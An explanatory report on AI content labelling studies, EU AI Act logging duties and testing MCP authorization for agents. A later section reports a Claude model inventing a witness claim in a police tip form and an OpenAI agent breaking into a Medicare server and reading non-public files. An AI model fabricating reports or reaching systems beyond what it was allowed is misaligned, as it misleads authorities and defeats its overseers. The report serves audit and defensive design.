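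YouTube began to label music made mainly with generative AI on 14 October 2026. Two weeks later, Token Runner's *The Label That Isn't There* (2026) checked nine uploads by three acts that the music press had described as AI-made and found no labels. But the checker found no labelled song anywhere, so either YouTube failed to label these songs or it labelled them and the chosen web pages do not yet display the label. Step 3 of the audit therefore calls for checking something known to have a label.

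Hutchinson (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, that Instagram is now putting more of the burden on creators to label their own AI images and videos. The next audit should therefore test declared and undeclared uploads separately, because labels on declared files would show that Instagram's form works, but not that Instagram can recognise AI content the uploader hasn't declared.

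### What labels do to viewers

A label that passes every test may still not change how people respond to a post. In *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025), Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues randomly assigned 911 people to see social media posts with one of ten label designs or none. The labels made people more likely to believe that the content was AI-generated, and the design affected how much they trusted the label. The labels did not significantly change people's willingness to like, comment on or share the posts. This is a success for a duty to inform people, but discouraging for a policy meant to slow the spread of fakes.

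Labelling a message as AI-written may not make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed AI-written arguments about public policies to 1,601 Americans. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten participants in the labelled groups believed the label, but it had no significant effect on how far they changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they meant to share it. The result applies less to faked evidence, because its value depends on where it came from, whereas an argument can be good whoever wrote it.

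*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, in which people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or another wrong. Some were first warned that the video was fake. The confession still influenced their judgements of guilt, even when they believed the warning. The samples are small, and people may judge guilt differently in a laboratory than on a jury. But the finding is more worrying for labels than the one on persuasion, because viewers who believed the warning had no good reason to give the confession any weight.

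Labels can also reduce belief in true content. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling headlines "AI-generated" lowered their perceived accuracy and participants' willingness to share them, whether the headlines were true or false. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling headlines "false". Participants assumed that "AI-generated" meant AI had written the whole headline without supervision, which is a reason for labels to distinguish "generated" from "modified".

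The experiments had conflicting results on whether labels affect sharing. They tested different material, including headlines, policy arguments and social media posts, and a non-significant result does not prove that there was no effect. A drafter should not count on labels having a large effect on sharing.

When only some content is labelled, people may also take the absence of a label as a sign that content is genuine. The best-known experiment on this tested fact-check warnings, not AI labels. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. When there were no warnings, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When half of the false headlines had a warning, the figure fell to 16.1% for those but rose to 36.2% for the false headlines without one.

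The average across all the false headlines was therefore about 26%, a much smaller improvement than for the headlines with warnings alone. If only a third had carried a warning, as in Indicator's first audit, and the other figures had stayed the same, the average would have been 29.5%, almost exactly what it was with no warnings. AI labels are milder than fact-checks and may cause less of this effect, but a platform that labels a third of AI content still can't assume it gets a third of the benefit.

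### What full compliance would change

If every generator marked its output, every platform read the marks and every deployer obeyed Article 50(4), most AI-generated pictures and videos from mainstream products would reach viewers with a label. People would know where the content came from without needing a detector, and the implied-truth problem would shrink because fewer labels would be missing. A journalist or regulator could also identify which company had failed to add a label, whereas now the generator and the platform can blame each other.

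Many fakes would still have no label. Someone can run an open-weight model without its watermark or strip the marks from a file. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* warns that deciding who is liable under the Act could then be difficult. Article 50(4) does not cover a fake made without AI, and AI-written articles need no label once an editor has properly reviewed them. Deployers don't have to label what they published before 2 August 2026.

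A label also does not make harmful content acceptable. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it has no bearing on whether the content is illegal, so a labelled deepfake can still be defamatory or an unlawful intimate image. A conforming label may be a poor remedy for the person shown in a fake confession, since some viewers will think less of them even while believing the label. Taking the video down would help that person more, but Article 50(4) does not require it.

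## Testing logs and audit records

An *audit record* is a log entry kept so that someone, such as an investigator or a customer's lawyer, can later establish what a system did. The EU AI Act's logging duties cover only *high-risk* AI systems, a legal category that includes software for ranking job applicants, scoring exams and assessing people's credit. They probably wouldn't apply to Calder's customer-service chatbot. But suppose the bank also builds an AI agent for loan applications. The agent reads the form, fetches a credit report, scores the applicant and drafts a letter, and a Calder employee approves or overrules the result.

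### Three duties and two dates

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be designed to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation.

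Articles 19 and 26(6), both quoted in a guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025), require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. If another lender rented the loan agent but only Calder's servers held the logs, Calder would have to keep them.

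The EU AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German electrical engineering association, advises keeping logs only for "legally mandated periods", which may be misread as permission to delete everything after six months. Banks must keep these logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires, so Calder's retention period may come from that law. A tester can fail a period shorter than six months unless the company names the law that allows it, but deciding whether eight months is "appropriate" takes judgement.

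None of these requirements apply yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives a starting date of 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring. The date for systems under Annex I, which covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028.

### What the two draft standards specify

The Act prescribes no log format. Two standards are supposed to supply the detail. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), ISO/IEC 24970 is the international technical specification, and EN 18229-1, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, builds on it and links it to the Act.

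In the 2025 draft of *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (iTeh Standards), a log entry can contain a time, the component that produced the entry, an event type code, the data itself and a severity rating. The draft groups the triggers for logging into ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. The provider must document how it chose the events, how accurate its timestamps are and what the system does if the log runs out of memory. The draft includes a sample data structure but, as VDE notes, does not impose a fixed schema.

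iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (May 2026 draft) concentrates on traceability, which it defines for Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs enough of how the system functioned to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Providers must set the level of traceability according to the harm that could occur. If the harm is irreversible, for instance, they must keep the logs until someone could identify the harm and attribute it, which might take years.

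EN 18229-1 is still a draft. It went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and iTeh Standards lists a planned publication date of 30 May 2027, six months before the first duties apply. The status of ISO/IEC 24970 is less clear. It had reached its final draft by June 2026, according to Smith. The German standards body DIN cites it as "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" on its project page *Artificial intelligence*, which suggests that it has been published or soon will be, but the page offers only the 2025 draft. The European edition is due in June 2027. Anyone who cites either standard in a contract should give the version's date.

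Under EU law, a product that meets a *harmonised standard* is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. This presumption applies only once the Official Journal has cited the standard, so publication alone doesn't give a company legal protection. EN 18286, which covers quality management, is the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. It was announced on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

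### Why the provider chooses the events

Both drafts leave the list of events to a risk assessment. ISO/IEC 24970 requires the provider to consider risk when deciding which events to detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant ones to log. This is hard to avoid in a law that covers both credit scoring and medical devices. A list of events that suited an insulin delivery system, one of the examples in AESIA's guide, would be useless for credit scoring. The ISO/IEC draft also states that developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is running, and that the answer changes over time.

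The test is weaker when each company decides which events to log based on its own risk assessment. Suppose Calder logs every credit report that its agent requests, and a rival logs only its agent's final score. A tester can check that each company has a list of events, has justified it in writing and records everything on it. To fail the rival for leaving out credit reports, the tester would first have to decide that its risk assessment was wrong, and two careful assessors might disagree about that. The rival's test is also easier to pass, because it has fewer events to record.

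The Act makes one exception, for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. These must at least record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A tester can check all four. But the only inputs that must be recorded are those that led to a match, so if the system fails to recognise a wanted man, the required records may contain nothing about him. This limit also protects the privacy of other people who pass the camera without being matched.

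A buyer or regulator can restore a pass-or-fail test by listing what the log must record for one type of product. For the loan agent, this list (called Annex 3 here) might include every request to an outside service, every score, every letter and every decision by an employee. Four separate tests then apply to the log.

### Is the record well formed?

In the first and simplest test, a program reads each record and checks that the required fields are there, the time is valid and the event code is on the list. The drafter has to supply the format because the standards don't.

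For agents, an obvious starting point is OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports its own activity. It records a job as a *trace* made up of *spans*. Each span covers one operation and has a start time, an end time and a reference to the span that set it off. One loan application might produce a span for the whole job and, beneath it, a span for each model call and each tool use. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give standard names to details such as the model requested and the tool used, so that one program can read logs from several makers.

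Engineers designed OpenTelemetry mainly to find faults and slow services, and some of the ways people use it are wrong for audits. Its conventions make it optional to record prompt text and the data passed to tools, because they may be sensitive. Operators also commonly keep only a sample of traces to save money. A log that holds 10% of traces can be well formed and still have no records for the other 90% of applicants.

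A useful negative test checks whether an applicant can forge a log record. In a plain-text log with one record per line, an applicant could type a line break into the "employer" field, followed by text that looks like a record of an employee approving the loan. The tester submits such a form, and the log passes if it stores all the text in that field as the applicant's answer.

### Is the log complete?

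To find out whether records are missing, the tester needs a list of events that doesn't come from the log, which a script can provide. The tester picks 20 types of event from Annex 3 and triggers each one 50 times, for 1,000 events. Each event belongs to a separate application for a different sum, from €10,001 to €11,000, so that the tester can match each record to its event. Counting lines isn't enough, because a log with ten missing events and ten duplicates would also have 1,000 lines.

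Suppose a test triggers 50 events of each of 20 types, and the log records all 50 for 19 of the types but only 31 of the 50 credit report requests that timed out. The log is 98.1% complete overall, but it is missing 38% of the timeouts, which are the kind of event an investigator would want to see. The threshold should therefore be zero missing events for every type, with the results for each type published separately.

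If no records are missing, treating the 50 cases of one type as independent random trials gives a 95% upper bound of about 6% on the share that goes missing. Logging faults are usually less random than this assumes. If the programmers forgot to log a type of event, all 50 records will be missing. A fault that occurs only when the servers are busy may never show up in a laboratory with little traffic. The tester should therefore run the script again under heavy load, then fill the disk, disconnect the log server and kill the program halfway through a request.

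ISO/IEC 24970 requires providers to document what happens in such failures but leaves the response to them. A stricter clause would fix it:

*Clause E. Before every action listed in Annex 3, the agent MUST store a record of what it is about to do. If it cannot store the record, it MUST NOT act.*

The requirement that an agent store a record before it acts is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, so a monitor at the boundary can enforce it. If the agent also stores a second record with the result, a first record without a second shows where it crashed. The requirement suits loans, which can wait, but would be dangerous for an insulin pump, because a full log would stop delivery. A pump with a full log should keep delivering insulin, hold new records in spare memory and sound an alarm.

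The test script can check only for events that somebody thought of. If the agent can write and run its own programs, its log may show only "ran script" when the script contacted six websites. The tester can look for such gaps by comparing the agent's log with an independent record from the network gateway, the machine through which the agent's traffic leaves the bank. If the gateway counted 1,040 outgoing requests and the agent recorded 1,000, Calder has to explain the 40 missing from the agent's log.

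### Can someone alter the log unnoticed?

Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) don't mention tampering. The ISO/IEC draft requires organisations to identify what they need to protect a log's integrity but doesn't specify a method. A common one is a *hash chain*, which links each record to the one before it.

Take five records from one loan application: the form arrives, the agent fetches a credit report, it scores the applicant 612 and recommends rejection, an employee approves the rejection, and the letter goes out. If H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and h(0) is an agreed starting value, the log stores beside each record the value

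h(*i*) = H(h(*i* − 1), record *i*)

Each hash therefore depends on every record so far. Suppose that 612 should have been enough for a loan, the applicant complains, and someone at the bank changes the score in record 3 to 512. A checking program recomputes h(3) from the altered record, and the result doesn't match the stored value. If they delete record 3 instead, the program combines h(2) with record 4, and the result doesn't match the stored h(4).

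A more careful culprit would recompute the hashes too. The formula is public, so anyone who can write to the whole log can change record 3, recalculate h(3), h(4) and h(5), and leave a consistent chain. The culprit could also cut off the last two records, because the first three still form a valid chain. Somebody outside the bank who already holds the original h(5) can detect either change.

| What someone does | Chain alone | Chain, with the latest hash held elsewhere |
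|---|---|---|
| Edits or deletes record 3 | Exposed | Exposed |
| Edits record 3 and recomputes the later hashes | Not exposed | Exposed |
| Cuts off records 4 and 5 | Not exposed | Exposed |
| Never writes a record of the event | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| Writes a false record at the time | Not exposed | Not exposed |

The last two rows show why completeness needs a separate test. A chain protects only what is entered into it, so it won't detect anything an agent dishonestly leaves out before writing the record.

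Sending the latest SHA-256 hash to an outsider every hour takes only about 280 kilobytes a year, since each hash is 32 bytes. The outsider, which might be an auditor or a time-stamping authority like those C2PA uses, can learn practically nothing about Calder's customers from the hashes. Someone inside the bank could still rewrite entries added since the last hash was sent, so the clause should state the interval.

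The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a working group called SCITT with a more elaborate design. A company submits a signed statement to a log that can only grow, and gets back a receipt proving that the log contains it. The group designed this for software supply chains, but the statement could also be the latest hash from an agent's log. Public logs of web certificates work in a similar way. Drafters should be careful with IETF documents on agents, since anyone can submit an "Internet-Draft" and it expires after six months unless its author renews it.

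The test is quick. The tester copies the log, makes each of the changes listed in the first three rows, and runs the checking program, which must flag the change every time.

### Can an investigator reconstruct the event?

A log can pass all three tests and still leave the applicant's question unanswered. If it shows a request for a credit report but not the report that came back, nobody can tell whether the agent misread a good report or correctly read a bad one. Fetching the report again or rerunning the model may not help, because the credit bureau may have updated the report and the model can give a different answer to the same input.

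A natural way to test logs is to have one tester stage 20 scripted incidents, such as an employee overruling the agent or an out-of-date model scoring an application. A second tester, who hasn't seen the script, uses only the logs to answer five questions about each incident: which version was running, what information it had, what it did, who approved the result and what happened next. Each of the 100 answers can be marked right or wrong against the script, and a drafter could require 95 to be right.

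This exercise is less repeatable than checking a hash, because a skilled investigator will do better than a novice with the same log. It is the closest of the four to the draft European definition of traceability. It doesn't show why the model produced its score, which may depend on internal calculations that no log entry describes. For most complaints, though, knowing the model's input and output is a large improvement.

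EN 18229-1's definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't occur. For example, if Calder's rules give an employee two days to review each rejection and nobody opens the file in that time, the missed review is an event. Such events are especially hard to log because software can record them only if somebody has set a timer, so the staged incidents should include a few.

### Privacy and storage as competing requirements

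Reconstruction is easiest when the log keeps everything, including the form, the credit report, the model's input and every draft of the letter, but such a log is also the most attractive to a thief. The ISO/IEC draft requires providers to justify the limits they place on logging for privacy or resource reasons, and acknowledges that logging adds cost and can slow a system down.

Suppose Calder handles 20,000 applications a day. If the log stores fifty 2-kilobyte records per application, it grows by 2 gigabytes a day, or about 370 gigabytes over six months, which fits on one ordinary disk. If the agent calls its model 20 times per application and the log stores 200 kilobytes of input each time, the total is 80 gigabytes a day, or nearly 15 terabytes over six months. A large bank can afford that, but a small company with a busier agent might not be able to. Storing more input also makes the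 privacy problem larger.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the short records for the full period and the complete text for perhaps 60 days, with a rule that text relevant to a complaint or an alarm must not be deleted. The risk is that a complaint arrives after the text has been deleted. If the Act requires the complete text for traceability, Calder can't use this compromise and has to restrict who can read the text instead.

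Deleting a customer's record, as the law may require, also breaks a hash chain: every check from that point fails. The usual remedy is to keep personal details outside the chain and store in it only a hash of those details combined with a random number. Calder can then delete the details and the random number, and the chain still passes. If the hash were made from the details alone, someone could recover a phone number by hashing every possible number until one matched.

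Deletion needs its own test, because a company could otherwise satisfy every logging clause by keeping its records forever. The tester adds a record for a fictitious applicant with an unusual name and confirms that the investigator can find it the day before the retention period ends. After the deadline for erasing copies and backups, the tester searches all of them for the name.

### The Philadelphia tip and the Medicare breach

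In two incidents in 2026, companies had records of what their agents had done but took weeks to notice.

The first involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given it the job of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia that had a police tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area at the time, and submitted the form. Anthropic later noted that the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model's instructions banned logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form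 submissions".

The false tip was then recorded in Anthropic's test logs and in the police department's files, although the notification email had gone to spam. Nobody noticed either record until Anthropic found the one in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

In the second incident, on 18 June, an OpenAI model broke into a server behind an Australian Medicare statistics page by finding a way to make it run the model's instructions without an account or password. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model read both public and non-public files. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed, and *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI's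 review found no evidence that the model had reached individual records.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports, based on OpenAI's account, that the company discovered the access in mid-August. OpenAI was reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in a separate incident. So OpenAI had kept enough information to find the Medicare breach, but apparently nothing had prompted anyone to look earlier.

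| | Philadelphia tip | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 July | 18 June |
| Company discovered it | 28 September, 72 days later | Mid-August, about eight weeks later |
| Company disclosed it | Public report on 9 October, 83 days after the event | Email to the agency on 10 September, 84 days after the event |

Article 12 probably wouldn't have covered either agent even if it had been in force, because both were running in their makers' own tests rather than in a high-risk product. More logging wouldn't have solved the problem, which was that neither company had an alarm. Both could reconstruct the event once they looked, and both looked within the six-month minimum retention period.

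An alarm can have its own clause:

*Clause F. When an agent in a test submits a form to a website that its operator does not control, the operator's software MUST alert a named employee within one hour.*

To test the rule, set-up consists of a harmless website with a form, and the tester sends the agent there and times the alert. The rule would have caught the Philadelphia tip on the night it happened if the employee had read the alert. An agent that fills in hundreds of forms a day would produce hundreds of alerts, which people would soon ignore, so blocking forms by default might be better. The Medicare breach would have been harder to catch because the instructions passed through a public reporting interface and might have resembled ordinary queries. An alert for any website not on an approved list would have worked if the agent had no reason to be on that server.

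OpenAI waited about four weeks after its discovery before emailing a public inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible, checked once a day. The agency read the email on 11 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity, on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. OpenAI has since said that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Philadelphia's police called the delay in their own case "unacceptable".

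A drafter can set a deadline for telling the people affected, as some US states now do for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. If the deadline runs from discovery, a company that never reads its logs will never miss it. The drafter therefore needs to pair it with a requirement like Clause F, whose deadline runs from the event. The company should also test the notification route by sending the agency a practice notice, and both sides should record how long it takes to reach someone who can act on it.

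## Testing authorization between AI agents and tools

Authorization limits what an agent can do, usually through an *access token*, a string that gives software limited permission to use a service on someone's behalf. The token passes between two products, often from different companies, so a tester can check whether the service accepts a valid token and rejects an invalid one.

Many agents reach their tools through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open protocol for connecting AI applications to tools and data. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers download MCP's official Python and TypeScript libraries more than 97 million times a month. The protocol's current access rules, in *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), date from the 28 July 2026 revision. They rely on OAuth, a family of internet standards that lets one program act for a user on another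 company's service without learning the user's password.

### One connection, step by step

Suppose a loan officer at Calder asks an AI assistant on her laptop to schedule a meeting, and a company called Tessel hosts her calendar. In OAuth's terms, the assistant is the *client*, and Tessel's MCP server, which gives access to the calendar, is the *resource server*. An *authorization server* checks who the user is and issues tokens. Tessel might run this server itself or leave it to a specialist.

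The assistant first asks for the calendar without a token, and Tessel's server refuses with the code 401 ("unauthorized"). The refusal stops anyone who has only found the server's address. It also begins *discovery*, in which the assistant finds out where to apply for a token. The assistant uses either the refusal or a standard address on Tessel's site to find a short metadata file that names Tessel's authorization server. It then fetches that server's metadata, which gives the server's login address and its *issuer identifier*, a web address that serves as its name.

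An attacker could publish a metadata file under an honest server's name. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) therefore requires the assistant to check that the issuer identifier in the file is identical to the one it used to find the file. For example, the assistant must reject a file from attacker.example that gives its issuer as honest.example.

The authorization server must also identify the program requesting access. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) allows three methods. Calder could register the assistant in advance. More often, the two sides have no prior relationship, and the assistant's maker publishes a *client ID metadata document* on its own website. The document's address serves as the assistant's ID. The older method, *dynamic client registration*, lets a program register itself automatically, but the July revision deprecated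 it. Each method gives the authorization server the *redirect addresses* to which it may send the result of a login. The server must refuse any other address, because an attacker could otherwise send the officer a login link that delivers the result to the attacker.

The assistant opens the authorization server's login page in the officer's browser, where she logs in and approves the request. Her approval covers a *scope*, such as reading the calendar but not changing it. The browser then passes a one-time *authorization code* to the assistant, which exchanges it for a token.

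Another program on the laptop might intercept the code. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) makes a stolen code useless. Before the login, the assistant generates a random secret and sends the authorization server only the secret's hash. When the assistant later submits the code, it includes the secret, and the server checks that the secret's hash matches the one it received earlier. Even a thief with both the code and the hash can't work out the secret. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), the assistant must refuse to continue if the authorization server's metadata does not list PKCE support.

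An assistant with many tools may deal with many authorization servers, one of which may be malicious. In a *mix-up attack*, the malicious server tricks the assistant into sending it a code that an honest server issued. To prevent this, the assistant records which server it chose and compares that server's issuer identifier with the one that arrives with the code. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists this check among the July additions. But sending the identifier is only recommended (SHOULD) for authorization servers, and if a server has never announced that it sends one, the assistant may continue without it. The protocol's maintainers expect to make sending it mandatory (MUST) in a later revision.

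Finally, the assistant receives the token and presents it to Tessel. The assistant had to name Tessel's server when it applied for the token, so that the authorization server could issue one for that service alone. The service a token is issued for is called its *audience*. Tessel must check that it is the token's audience before it processes the request. Suppose the assistant also uses a travel-booking tool that shares Tessel's authorization server. If Tessel skipped the check, a dishonest travel company could use the token the assistant sent it to read the officer's calendar. Tessel must also not pass the officer's token on to other services, and needs a separate token for each one it calls.

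The audience check depends on an authorization server, but the specification doesn't cover how that server works internally. The assistant must name the service it needs to access, even if the authorization server ignores the name. If the server does ignore it, Tessel must refuse the token or confirm in another way that the token was intended for Tessel. An assistant and a calendar that both conform to the specification may therefore still fail to connect.

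### What the rules leave out

Authorization is optional in MCP, so a server with no access control can conform. The July revision has not changed this. If a server reached over the web supports authorization, it SHOULD follow the authorization rules.

Many remote MCP servers don't require authentication. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers through search engines that index internet-connected devices. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without credentials. Most of the open servers examined were tests or demonstrations, but one belonged to a company's internal sales system and exposed more than 5,000 records, with customers' names, phone numbers and addresses. Its owner had left out authentication by mistake, which an MCP conformance test would not have caught.

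A buyer can close this gap with a clause of its own:

*Clause G. Every MCP server that the bank's agents reach over a network MUST implement the authorization rules in the MCP revision of 28 July 2026, and MUST refuse any access token issued for another service.*

Clause G does not cover servers that run on the user's own computer. The assistant starts such a server as an ordinary program and exchanges text with it directly, over a channel called STDIO. Under the July text, these servers should not follow the authorization rules and should instead take any passwords or keys from the computer's settings. The exemption is reasonable, because a malicious program on the laptop can usually read the officer's files without going through MCP. For these servers, Calder needs a different control, such as a list of approved programs that its device-management software enforces.

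The rules also do little about an agent that misuses a valid token. This can happen after a prompt injection, in which the agent mistakes text in a web page or email for instructions.

### Five clauses as tests

These negative tests cover all three kinds of product in the loan officer's connection.

| Product under test | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar server | Requests the calendar without a token | Code 401, with the metadata file available through the refusal or at the standard address |
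| Assistant | Sets up an authorization server whose metadata gives another server's issuer identifier | The assistant doesn't use the metadata, and no login page opens |
| Assistant | Deletes the line that announces PKCE support from the metadata | The assistant refuses to continue |
| Authorization server | Starts a login with a redirect address that nobody registered | No code reaches that address |
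| Calendar server | Presents a genuine, unexpired token issued for the travel tool | Code 401, and nothing in the calendar changes |

Each negative test needs a matching positive test, because an assistant that never connects to anything would otherwise pass both of its tests. For the travel token, the tester gets two tokens from the same authorization server, for the same user and scope but with different audiences. The tester first confirms that the calendar accepts its own token, then checks that it refuses the travel token. The travel token must not have expired, or the calendar might refuse it for that reason without checking the audience.

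The request should have a visible effect, such as creating a meeting called "Token test". A badly written server might create the meeting before returning 401, and a tester who checked only the status code would pass it.

In a sixth test, the tester presents a read-only token and tries to create a meeting. The Model Context Protocol specification states that servers MUST return the appropriate code, and lists 403, "forbidden", for insufficient permissions, but later states that a server SHOULD respond with 403 in this situation. A laboratory therefore can't tell whether returning another code is a failure. Calder's contract should state that the server MUST return 403 and, most importantly, that no meeting may be created.

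The contract also has to specify the MCP revision. MCP had four revisions in its first 12 months and has since had a fifth, which removed the opening handshake and added the issuer check on codes. An assistant could have passed a laboratory's tests in June and failed the same laboratory's updated tests in August without any change to the assistant's code.

### How existing servers perform

The largest survey of MCP servers comes from Arcade, a company that sells MCP hosting, authorization and evaluation tools. In *Rules Are Not Suggestions*, a conference talk on 2 April, Dreyer (2026) reported that 94% of 41,924 servers failed at least one requirement and 85% failed two or more. Arcade profits if developers decide they need help with compliance, so its checks are worth comparing with the specification.

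| Arcade's check | Servers that failed | Position in the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the metadata file | 67% | Mandatory for servers that use MCP authorization |
| Refuses with code 401 | 22% | Mandatory for servers that use MCP authorization |
| Gives login details in the refusal (the WWW-Authenticate header) | 24% | Not mandatory since November 2025 if the metadata file is at a standard address |
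| Checks which website a request came from (the Origin header) | More than 80% | Mandatory since November 2025, on Dreyer's timeline |

Dreyer's slides mark the WWW-Authenticate header as a MUST. The revision current when he spoke, Model Context Protocol (2025), let a server use either the header or a standard address for its metadata, so some of the 24% may have broken no rule. The slides also date the duty to publish the metadata file to November 2025, but label it a SHOULD in the list of failures. Descope (2025), another company that sells authorization software, dates that duty to June 2025. The sources also disagree on the date of the duty to name the intended service when requesting a token. Dreyer lists it under November 2025, but Zhou and colleagues and WorkOS (2026) place it in the June 2025 revision.

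A larger uncertainty is which servers Arcade counted. It scanned source code with one tool and tested running servers with another, but the slides don't break down the 41,924 or give the number of servers each rate is based on. A server without authorization doesn't need to publish login metadata or return 401, so including such servers would inflate the failure rates. Arcade probably excluded at least some of them from the 401 check, since more than 22% would otherwise have failed.

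The 94% also includes faults unrelated to access. Of 218,410 tools, 43,251 had an empty or unusable description of the inputs they accept, which mainly makes it harder for an agent to use them correctly. The survey is good evidence that developers often ignore the specification, but it doesn't show that an attacker could get into 94% of servers.

Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University, tested far fewer servers but tried actual attacks. They replaced the redirect address with one of their own, removed the PKCE values and reused authorization codes. All 119 servers had at least one flaw, with 325 flaws in total. People checked all 379 original alerts by hand and threw out 54, which makes the count fairly reliable.

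The 119 servers are not a random sample, however, and the best-protected servers are likely to be missing. The team started with 2,428 servers that used OAuth and kept the 1,118 that advertised dynamic client registration, because it could test those without registering by hand at each one. It then dropped 316 servers whose strict company access controls kept it out, as well as duplicates and servers that did not work.

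Flaws in dynamic client registration affected 96.6% of the 119. One kind let an anonymous program register any redirect address with an authorization server. The method is partly at fault because it is designed to let unknown programs register themselves. Client ID metadata documents help somewhat. An attacker can publish one, but the authorization server must show the user which site will receive the authorization code, and it may limit the documents it accepts to those from trusted websites.

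Neither survey reported how many servers accept a token issued for another service, perhaps because testing this from outside requires access to a second service that shares the authorization server.

### The official conformance suite

MCP's maintainers publish a free conformance suite. To test a client's authorization, the suite starts a mock MCP server and a mock authorization server, then runs the client against them, as the documentation for *testclient* (2026) describes. To test a server, the suite connects to the server's address and runs a list of scenarios.

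Dreyer complained in April that the suite's authorization tests covered only clients and did not check whether a server refused a bad token. Developers have since worked on server tests. *Conformance Coverage*, a status page for one MCP toolkit, lists a set of them, but they are on a branch of a developer's own copy of the suite rather than in the official one. The scenarios for the July revision were available only in early "alpha" releases of the suite, according to developers of the web framework Plain.

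*Conformance evidence* reports one server's results on the suite. The official runner selected 50 scenarios for the July revision and scored 37, all of which passed. Nine of the 13 unscored scenarios failed, with 30 failed assertions between them, but the runner still reported success overall. That result is fair because all nine concerned an optional extension that the server does not offer. However, a buyer who sees only "37/37 passed" should ask for the full report and check that the unscored scenarios cover features the buyer doesn't need.

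Sun and colleagues measured how much the official suite misses. They ran an alpha release of the suite on reference servers built with the official Python and TypeScript libraries, and both servers passed all 42 applicable checks. Their own program compared the libraries' code with the specification and tested each apparent gap by sending the library input it should reject. It confirmed 13 gaps in the Python library and 19 in the TypeScript one, none of which the suite had exposed. For example, the Python library accepted 1,001 for a number that the specification limits to the range from 0 to 1.

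The suite missed these gaps mainly because it sends correct messages. Adding tests with faulty messages is difficult because a test client built with an official library may block them before they are sent, so Sun and colleagues used a plain web client to test public servers. All 32 servers accepted two malformed web addresses in the descriptions that client and server exchange when they connect.

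Most of the gaps are minor. Of the 32, 21 concern badly formatted addresses or data, and many servers caught a malformed address in an actual request for a resource. One gap in the TypeScript library concerns a mandatory authorization rule, but Sun and colleagues are withholding the details until the maintainers fix it. A more serious problem is that a library's faults reach every product built on it. Passing the official suite is still useful evidence that a product can communicate normally over MCP, but Calder would have to run the travel-token test itself.

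### The OpenID Foundation's interoperability test

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, has organised an interoperability test for MCP, which checks whether products from different makers work together. The foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit Dec 2026 MCP Security Interoperability Event* describes the test. The foundation plans to present the results at a conference from 7 to 9 December 2026.

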